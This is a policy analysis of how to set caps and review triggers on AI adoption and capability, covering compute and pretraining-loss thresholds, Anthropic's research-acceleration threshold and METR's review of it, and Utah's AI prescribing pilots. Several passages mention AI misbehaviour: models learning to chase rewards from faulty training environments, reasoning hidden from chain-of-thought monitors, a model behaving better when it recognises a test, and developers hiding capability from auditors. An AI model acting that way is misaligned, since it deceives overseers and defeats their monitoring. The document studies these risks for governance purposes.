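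The permit board already knows how many clerks leave and how many it hires, so it needs no dashboard. It could require a review in any year when the service replaces fewer than half of the clerks who leave. In the example, the service replaced eight of 20, so the review would begin after the first year, with 188 clerks still employed. The board could then ask whether the tool or the budget was responsible for the low replacement rate while it still had experienced staff to train new clerks.

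## Limiting the models themselves

The permit board has no control over how capable the model behind its tool becomes, but a government could limit that capability. Thousands of institutions adopt AI, whereas only a few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator would have far fewer organisations to watch. Any such limit needs a unit of measurement, and legislators have chosen the amount of computing used to train a model. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated a different unit, how well the model predicts text.

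### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Suppose 25,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Together they perform 10²⁶ operations.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use 10²⁶ to define the frontier models they cover. These thresholds are closer to triggers than to caps, because a developer that exceeds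 one takes on legal duties but may still train the model.

Compute does well on the first two tests. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against chip purchases and electricity bills. For years it also tracked capability, because bigger training runs produced better models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws in several jurisdictions largely relied on this link, and that it was weakening as companies turned to models that "reason" at length in use. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, has since sped up again. But developers also need fewer operations to reach a given capability. If that number falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A fixed threshold then lets more capable models through each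 year, even if every developer reports honestly.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many had taken far less. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) both report the statement, which also appears in an article Anthropic published the same day. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that the total includes later training as well as pretraining.

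"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have taken more. The figure also comes from Anthropic, and efficiency is a selling point. But McCandlish said that publishing it put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and since June Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10²⁵, which he expects to affect his company more than most. He also said that an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had already fallen outside the rules because of the 10²⁶ threshold.

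If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for about two years of progress, and legislators would then have to lower it again. The lower threshold would also cover more models that nobody worries about, because a wasteful developer can use 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre one.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and later training. A limit on all the computing a company devotes to research would therefore cover more than a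 limit on each run. Enforcing it would still depend on finding the computers, and backslashN worries that if frontier models need less compute than people thought, clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train them.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposal

Loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort put into it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so 50 per cent gives 0.69 and 25 per cent gives 1.39. Averaging over every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity.

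Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has a loss of 0.904 on the company's test data, so its perplexity is about 2.5. On average, it is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. An unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732, or a perplexity of about 2.1.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on 22 November. According to Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (2026), the timing was partly a response to news that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting text underlies most progress in AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.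 Perplexity is a single number that covers a wide range of abilities and, unlike an exam score, does not reach a maximum once models have mastered the questions. Developers can also measure it before later training begins, which may give warning of abilities that nobody yet tests for.

He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when losses reach roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

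Loss may soon reach that range. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in under three months and to 0.68 in four. The estimate of the faster rate is based on few models and one set of test data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

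OpenAI's leaders endorsed the idea in a post on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

Even when companies report honestly, comparing their models requires a common unit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one developer's software divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other's divides it into 160, they would report losses of 0.92 and 0.75 per token. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a shared limit. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compares 19 models and finds that such differences can shift perplexity by up to 21.6 per cent. The problem can be fixed by dividing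 by characters instead of tokens and having an outside body test every model on the same unpublished text.

### Equal loss, different capability

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own losses in return and set out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The simplest is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success. 机器之心 gives his examples. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

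| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses come from different test data, so they can only be compared within a company. A rule that no OpenAI model may have a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Apart from GPT-4.5, a limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have restricted almost nothing the company released before 2026.

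Kaplan next objects that developers could easily game the limit. Customers do not pay for a low loss, and a developer could make the loss look worse than it need be by changing how it ends pretraining, or by training partly for some other objective, and still have an equally good product after reinforcement learning. By the permit office's calculation, only near-certain detection or an enormous penalty would deter this, because gaming takes almost no work and complying means giving up progress. Lowering a score for finished capability is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie to the evaluators.

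Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case of a model whose loss hides its ability. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if the test text contains a Z, yet the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a developer that switches to predicting several tokens at once and says, perhaps truthfully, that this works better. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities its developer has hidden.

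The last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make models less safe by pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to take a smaller, cheaper pretrained model and train it much more that way. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

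Kaplan also compares four models that went through later training together. In an automated audit, scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. He calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 is also the most likely to recognise a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his objection, because it shows what happened when pretraining improved, and he is concerned with what would happen if pretraining stayed the same and reinforcement learning intensified.

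OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk, that models with lower losses can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it. Kaplan accepts the evidence for this, including signs of it in Anthropic's own models, but expects AI monitors to improve as well. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track three things: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it to research stronger ones.

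These measures cover what loss misses, but evaluators can score a model's final capability only after training ends, and they need access that companies have seldom given. Using several measures also gives a company more grounds for arguing that it has not reached the limit, unless the rule specifies which measure decides. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor the systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

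### How much progress would escape a limit on loss

The exchange leaves open how much progress would continue if every developer obeyed a cap on pretraining without gaming it. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the AI safety group Aether, estimates this from open-weight models, whose loss outsiders can measure. Ivanov included every reasoning model that had a published score on the Epoch index and an available pretrained version, except one that was too large for the machine. The 19 models included were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

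He measured each pretrained model's loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. He then fitted a straight-line relationship:

Capability score = constant + (effect of loss × loss) + (yearly gain × release date)

After accounting for pretraining loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the first figure is 52 per cent of the second, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If this result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

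This is the closest thing to a measured leakage rate for any limit on AI, since it estimates how much of the prevented progress would return by other routes. The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimate barely changes with the kind of text, which also weakens the objection that OpenAI's losses are misleading because the company measured them on code.

Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially under a cap, when later training and longer reasoning would be the only ways to improve. Developers would move researchers and chips into both, which could push the rate above 52 per cent. The Claude models in the table give some support for a higher figure. They gained 10.5 points at constant loss between June 2024 and February 2025, or about 16 a year, though this was on Anthropic's version of the index and during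 an unusually good period for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best scores nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

The rate could also be lower, and the cap would then more than halve the pace. Later training may run out of improvements if the pretrained model never gets better, and nobody has tested this at the frontier. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the cap. Ivanov's estimate also leaves out gaming. He adds that halving the pace may still be worthwhile, and might even be the right amount.

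Larsen and colleagues support a cap on loss, but prefer other ways of slowing AI. Under a cap, they argue, companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could not fully use. Thieves could steal those methods, and the companies could apply them all at once when the cap ended, much as deposits returned to British banks after the "corset" controls were lifted. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit work on the methods.

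### Models already in use

Even a perfect cap on new models would change little for the permit service at first. The tool runs on an existing model, so offices could keep adopting it, and losing the same skills, jobs and fallback, even if no one trained a better one. Companies that could no longer compete on capability might compete harder on price and sales, which would spread existing models faster.

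A cap could delay harms that depend on abilities AI does not yet have. Suppose the tool cannot handle the engineering reports in chemical-storage applications, and would need to gain 20 points on the index to do so. That would take 18 months at 13.3 points a year, and about 35 months at 6.9. People would still have to decide the service's most serious cases for those 17 extra months, and the service could use the time to train reviewers. A cap could also delay the automation of jobs that AI cannot yet do, and the late stages of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, when institutions no longer need people's work at all. Monitoring might also stay ahead of the models for longer, which is the purpose of Pachocki's proposal.

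The delay prolongs some harms that better models would reduce. If the next model would have halved the tool's error rate, applicants face the additional mistakes for as long as the cap delays that model.

A permit board can decide which models its tool runs on, though not which models OpenAI or Anthropic trains. The contract could require the supplier to announce any change of model and to keep the old one running until the new one has passed the service's tests, which include planted errors. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so the contract must also state how long the old one will stay available.

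## Choosing between a cap and a review trigger, and setting the number

The permit board must also decide what happens when its chosen quantity reaches a set level. A cap takes effect without deliberation, so a wrong estimate does damage directly. Suppose the board caps at 40 per cent the share of applications that the tool settles, and estimates that share every quarter from a sample with a standard error of three points. If the true share is 37 per cent, about one estimate in six will exceed 40 by chance, and the odds of at least one such estimate in a year are roughly even. Under a cap, offices that were within the limit would then lose the tool, whereas a review trigger would only require the board to meet.

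A trigger can therefore work with a rough measure, but it relies on a body that has the legal power to stop adoption and enough information to use that power. The rule should also state what happens if the body does nothing. If adoption resumes after 90 days without a decision, members who find the question awkward can approve it by waiting. Keeping adoption paused until the body decides gives managers who want the tool a reason to press for a decision.

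### Weitzman on firm and flexible limits

The shape of the harm also matters. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974, the American economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of steering firms whose costs the government does not know. With pollution, the government can fix the total, or it can charge for each tonne and let firms decide how much to emit. If cleaning up turns out to be expensive, the charge lets pollution rise, while the fixed total makes firms pay whatever it takes. In the simplest version of his model:

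Advantage of the flexible limit = σ² × (c − h) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how quickly the cost of avoiding one more unit rises, and h is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises. The firm limit is better when h is larger than c. Greater uncertainty makes the choice matter more, but it does not change which instrument is better.

For the permit service, the cost of avoiding a unit is the benefit an office gives up by not using the tool. Each additional office that depends on the tool adds more outage harm than the one before, so h is high. For uncaught errors, h is close to zero because each additional application adds about the same expected number of errors. Weitzman's reasoning therefore supports a firm limit on dependence and a flexible one on errors.

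Weitzman's comparison helps only up to that point, because a charge lets every firm respond at once, whereas a board responds when it meets. The comparison also leaves out the new facts about the harm that a review can uncover, and he assumes that the government can measure the quantity. The board can also use both a review trigger and a cap, for example by holding a review at ten offices and refusing the sixteenth whatever the review concludes.

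### Working back from the harm

A trigger has to sit well below the level at which harm begins, because the total keeps rising while people deliberate and act:

Trigger = harm level ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the board expects harm once the tool settles 60 per cent of applications, that share doubles every nine months, and reviewing the tool and acting on the findings takes eighteen months. The share will double twice in that time, so the trigger must be set at 60 ÷ 4, or 15 per cent. Changing any one of these assumptions changes the trigger considerably.

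| Change in assumption | Trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The share doubles every six months | 7.5% |
| The figures arrive five months late | 10% |
| Harm begins at 40% | 10% |
| Growth slows as the share approaches 100% | 27% |
| Adoption stops within three months of the trigger | 48% |

The fifth row assumes an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of AI-settled to other applications doubles every nine months. This is the more realistic assumption because a share can't keep doubling for ever, but at a share of 4 or 5 per cent the two curves are almost identical and the board can't tell which one adoption is following. The last row shows how much a prompt pause helps, but it applies only if the harm depends on the current share. Skill loss builds up over time, so clerks could go on losing skills during a pause.

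A review at 15 per cent may come before any harm is visible, and a board that finds no harm will probably let adoption continue. It could schedule a second review at 30 per cent, but by then only nine months remain. The board should therefore use the first review to prepare its response, for instance by agreeing a retraining contract that it can activate later.

The board could instead hold a review as soon as it expects the share to reach 60 per cent within eighteen months. This replaces the fixed number in the rule with a forecast, so the trigger adjusts when adoption speeds up or slows down.

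### Several figures in one rule

Suppose the board watches three figures. Clerks leave 50 per cent of refusals unexamined, they miss 70 per cent of planted errors, and 30 per cent of offices fail the switching drill. An index that averages the three is 50. If the limit is 45, the easiest way to comply is to rehearse for the drill. Once only 10 per cent of offices fail it, the index falls to 43 and the service is within the limit, although clerks still miss 70 per cent of planted errors.

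A rule that triggers a review when any one figure passes its own threshold prevents this kind of evasion. It works best if lowering one figure through evasion raises another, as when clerks who click through refusals miss more planted errors. If the rule required all the figures to be high at once, an office could avoid review by lowering whichever figure was easiest to lower.

Acting on any one of several figures produces more false alarms. If each of three independent figures has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent. Requiring two high figures out of three reduces the chance to under 1 per cent, but an office with exactly two high figures can then avoid action by bringing one down. A false alarm from a review trigger leads only to an extra meeting, so any single high figure can be enough to start a review. Before a cap takes effect, a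 second count should confirm the first.

### Firms with 49 employees

People also respond to a threshold before they reach it. In France, many legal duties begin when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms between 1995 and 2007 clustered just below 50 employees, with a sharp drop in the number of firms above that size. It estimated that the cost of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) put the cost far lower, at about one employee's yearly salary when a firm first reaches 50 employees and very little after that.

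Some of the cluster may come from inaccurate reporting. In a 2022 policy brief, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues concluded that under-reporting by firms explains much of it. The permit board would want to know whether a cluster in its own figures was real or due to under-reporting. If nine offices reported that clerks left between 28 and 30 per cent of refusals unexamined, and none reported between 30 and 32, the board should recount those nine first.

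If the counts are right, offices that cluster just below 30 per cent are obeying the limit if it is a cap, but avoiding review indefinitely if it is a review trigger. A regulator's thousand institutions could all settle at 29 per cent, just as Irish developers could each stay below 70 hectares, and the total would then be 29 per cent without anyone having discussed it. The trigger should therefore apply to the total as well as to each institution, and a review should take place every few years even if no figure has reached the trigger level.

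### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a limit that loosens in stages. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published that month in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a sample every week. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the damage from a mistake.

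The number of patients is easy to count and hard to fake, but it measures experience rather than safety. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. The first 100 patients would have a 61 per cent chance of including no such case, and the first 500 would have an 8 per cent chance. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the second stage, when the doctor checks prescriptions only after patients have received them. If the weekly sample were ten prescriptions, such a mistake would turn up about once in 20 weeks.

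An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, shows how much the choice of unit can change the amount of review. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the first stage as 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10 per cent. If there were ten classes, the second version would require 2,500 checks before the system acted alone in all of them, compared with 250 in the first version.

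Whether a system meets a threshold also depends on which score is used. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from a small sample over the first five months. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second score is higher because it counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approves it. If Utah had required 95 per cent agreement before loosening supervision, the system would have failed on the first score and passed on the second.

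It is less clear who in Utah could have refused. Clinicians in charge of medical licensing there said that the Doctronic pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot's terms barred the AI from starting new prescriptions, as TechTarget notes, but nine months after its launch the state let another company, Nolla, use AI to start them. Nolla's system has its own approval and safeguards, so Utah did not break the earlier rule. But stages that apply to one company's patients do not limit how many such pilots a state approves or how much prescribing passes to AI in total.

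### A threshold that an expectation can meet

Anthropic uses a trigger for something much harder to count, the effect of AI on the pace of AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

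Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, so a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The company does not have to prove what caused the acceleration, because a plausible link is enough. With a stricter standard, the rule could have had the same problem as layoff notices that ask employers to name AI as the cause.

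In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traced the wording through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend.

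The word "expect" made the earlier declaration possible. Benchmark results describe research that finished months before, and waiting for them adds to the delay in the trigger formula. But Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or by when, so outsiders cannot check later whether the forecast was right. A company could also use this discretion to put off its duties by forecasting slower progress.

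A permit board that used a forecast could guard against this. Every quarter, its staff and an outside forecaster would each publish an estimate of the tool's share in eighteen months, and a review would follow if either estimate reached 60 per cent. The board would also compare old forecasts with what happened. If a forecaster's last four estimates were on average eight points too low, the board would add eight points to that forecaster's next estimate.

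Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans stronger security, complete logs of its AI development that AI will search for problems, and risk reports that an outside party reviews. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not promise to take them alone. An earlier version of the policy was closer to a cap. It tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

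Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the leakage formula, this is harm that returns through competitors. This is a serious objection to a cap that binds one company, but it does not apply to a cap on all of them. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern every leading developer. It also still promises to delay development where necessary if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

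Two of the company's own officials, the chief executive and a designated officer, judge whether each risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board and a trust that oversees the company. The board and the trust need to give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway.

### Who may see the evidence

The evaluator METR spent eleven weeks on the question, using extensive internal data from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it dropped to 1.4 when other companies' models were included.

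A range that wide cannot show whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed. In August, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that the company's figures implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. A difference of 0.03 in a figure this uncertain is a good reason to hold a review, but not to stop or permit anything.

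Outsiders cannot settle the matter either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted material, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined on 4 December to supply the missing information and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

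Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing methods that speed up research could cause the acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. But it is a much weaker argument against showing the data in confidence to a body with the power to act than against publishing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts redactions as necessary to get any report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

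Outside review is useful even without such power. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR could only publish these criticisms, and it still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests. In the permit service, the outside auditor who counts and the board that decides should both see everything, and the public should get the result, the method and a description of whatever the service withheld.

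### Keeping the limit in working order

Whoever does the count must be able to report an unwelcome figure. Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. A permit board could go further and appoint its auditor for a fixed term, so that nobody can dismiss the auditor after an unwelcome count.

Definitions will need to change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and published a marked-up comparison with each. The second, Anthropic explained in April, clarified the research threshold after readers found the wording unclear. Correcting a vague rule openly is better than leaving it in place, but frequent corrections make it hard to tell whether the quantity has changed or only its definition, as happened with NASA's AI inventory. When a definition changes, a board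 could require its auditor to calculate the figure under both definitions for a year, with the old one in force until the year ends.

Limits also outlast the reasons for them, as the discount for UHF television stations did. With an expiry date, the board has to defend the number again, say every three years. A cap that lapsed through inattention would be dangerous if the harm were hard to undo, so an expired cap could become a review trigger at the same level.

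The board should also publish how much time the service loses because of the limit. Each permit office decides about 500 applications a year, and the tool saves 20 minutes on each, which comes to about 167 hours a year per office. If a cap of twelve keeps the tool from eight offices that want it, the service loses about 1,330 hours every year. If a review begins at ten offices and delays the other ten by six months, the service loses about 830 hours once.

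A narrower pause would be less disruptive. The American policy institute IFP proposes thresholds for automated AI research. Developers who crossed one would have incentives to move resources from the risky activity into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. IFP also wants any near-term measure to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. Similarly, the permit board could suspend use of the tool only for drafting refusals and let offices keep using it to acknowledge applications and ask for missing documents.

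Under a cap of twelve offices, an office that asks for the tool after every place is taken could still get it if the board allowed exchanges. An office with few applications could give up its place to one with many. The number of dependent offices would stay at twelve, but they would handle a larger share of the service's applications, so the board would have to check that share too before approving the exchange.

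## A worked choice for a benefits agency

This example illustrates the whole choice with made-up figures for a benefits agency. The agency decides 1,000,000 claims a year in twenty offices of equal size, and each office chooses whether to adopt AI. In an office that adopts it, AI drafts the decision on 90 per cent of claims, and a central pool of reviewers checks the drafts. The reviewers have 150,000 hours a year and a careful check takes 15 minutes, so they can do 600,000 checks a year.

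The AI gets 4 per cent of its drafts wrong. Reviewers catch 80 per cent of those errors in a careful check and 50 per cent in a ten-minute one. Caseworkers get 3 per cent of their own decisions wrong and nobody checks their work, so without AI the agency would make 30,000 errors a year.

### Three levels of AI use

| AI share | Offices using AI | Review load | AI errors that escape | Caseworkers' errors | Total errors |
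|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | About 9 | 0.67 | 3,200 | 18,000 | 21,200 |
| 60% | About 13 | 1.00 | 4,800 | 12,000 | 16,800 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.50 | 18,000 | 3,000 | 21,000 |

At 60 per cent, for example, the AI drafts 600,000 decisions and gets 24,000 wrong, of which reviewers miss 4,800. Caseworkers decide the other 400,000 claims and get 12,000 wrong.

A share of 60 per cent would mean 4,400 fewer errors a year than a cap of 40 per cent. With no cap, all twenty offices adopt AI, reviewers have to shorten their checks to ten minutes, and the agency loses nearly all of that gain. The best of the three shares is 60 per cent, where the review load (hours of careful checking required divided by hours available) reaches 1. That point depends on how many reviewers the agency employs. With 180,000 reviewer hours, the load would reach 1 at 72 per cent, with 14,160 errors, and a cap fixed at 60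 per cent would be too low.

If the offices decided for themselves, they would go past this point. Suppose nineteen have adopted AI, and the catch rate falls evenly as checks shorten from 15 minutes to ten. When the last office adopts it, that office's own errors fall from 1,500 to 1,050, which its manager can reasonably call a success. But its 45,000 drafts shorten the checks for every office, and the other nineteen together make 1,080 more errors.

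The 40 per cent cap does badly because it leaves 50,000 reviewer hours unused. Experienced staff could use such hours to check caseworkers' decisions before any money goes out, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates for the American food-benefit programme in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. Michigan has begun using AI to help its staff do this, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). If the benefits agency used its spare hours this way, reviewers would check 200,000 caseworkers' decisions and catch 4,800 errors. The total would fall to 16,400, slightly lower than at a 60 per cent share.

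In this example, AI drafts are less accurate than caseworkers' decisions, and they end up with fewer errors only when reviewers check the drafts and nothing else. The stronger argument for a higher share is that it saves time. If a caseworker needs 40 minutes to decide a claim, raising the share from 40 to 60 per cent saves 133,000 hours a year. The agency could make up for the 400 extra errors by spending about 4,200 of those hours checking caseworkers' decisions.

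### If reviewers catch fewer errors

A catch rate of 80 per cent may be optimistic. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not deal with the errors adequately, and that they sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4 per cent of omissions.

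The table shows total errors at lower catch rates, assuming that a ten-minute check still catches five-eighths as many errors as a careful one.

| Errors caught by a careful check | Total at 40% AI share | Total at 60% | Total at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21,200 | 16,800 | 21,000 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 24,000 | 27,750 |
| 30% | 29,200 | 28,800 | 32,250 |
| 20% | 30,800 | 31,200 | 34,500 |

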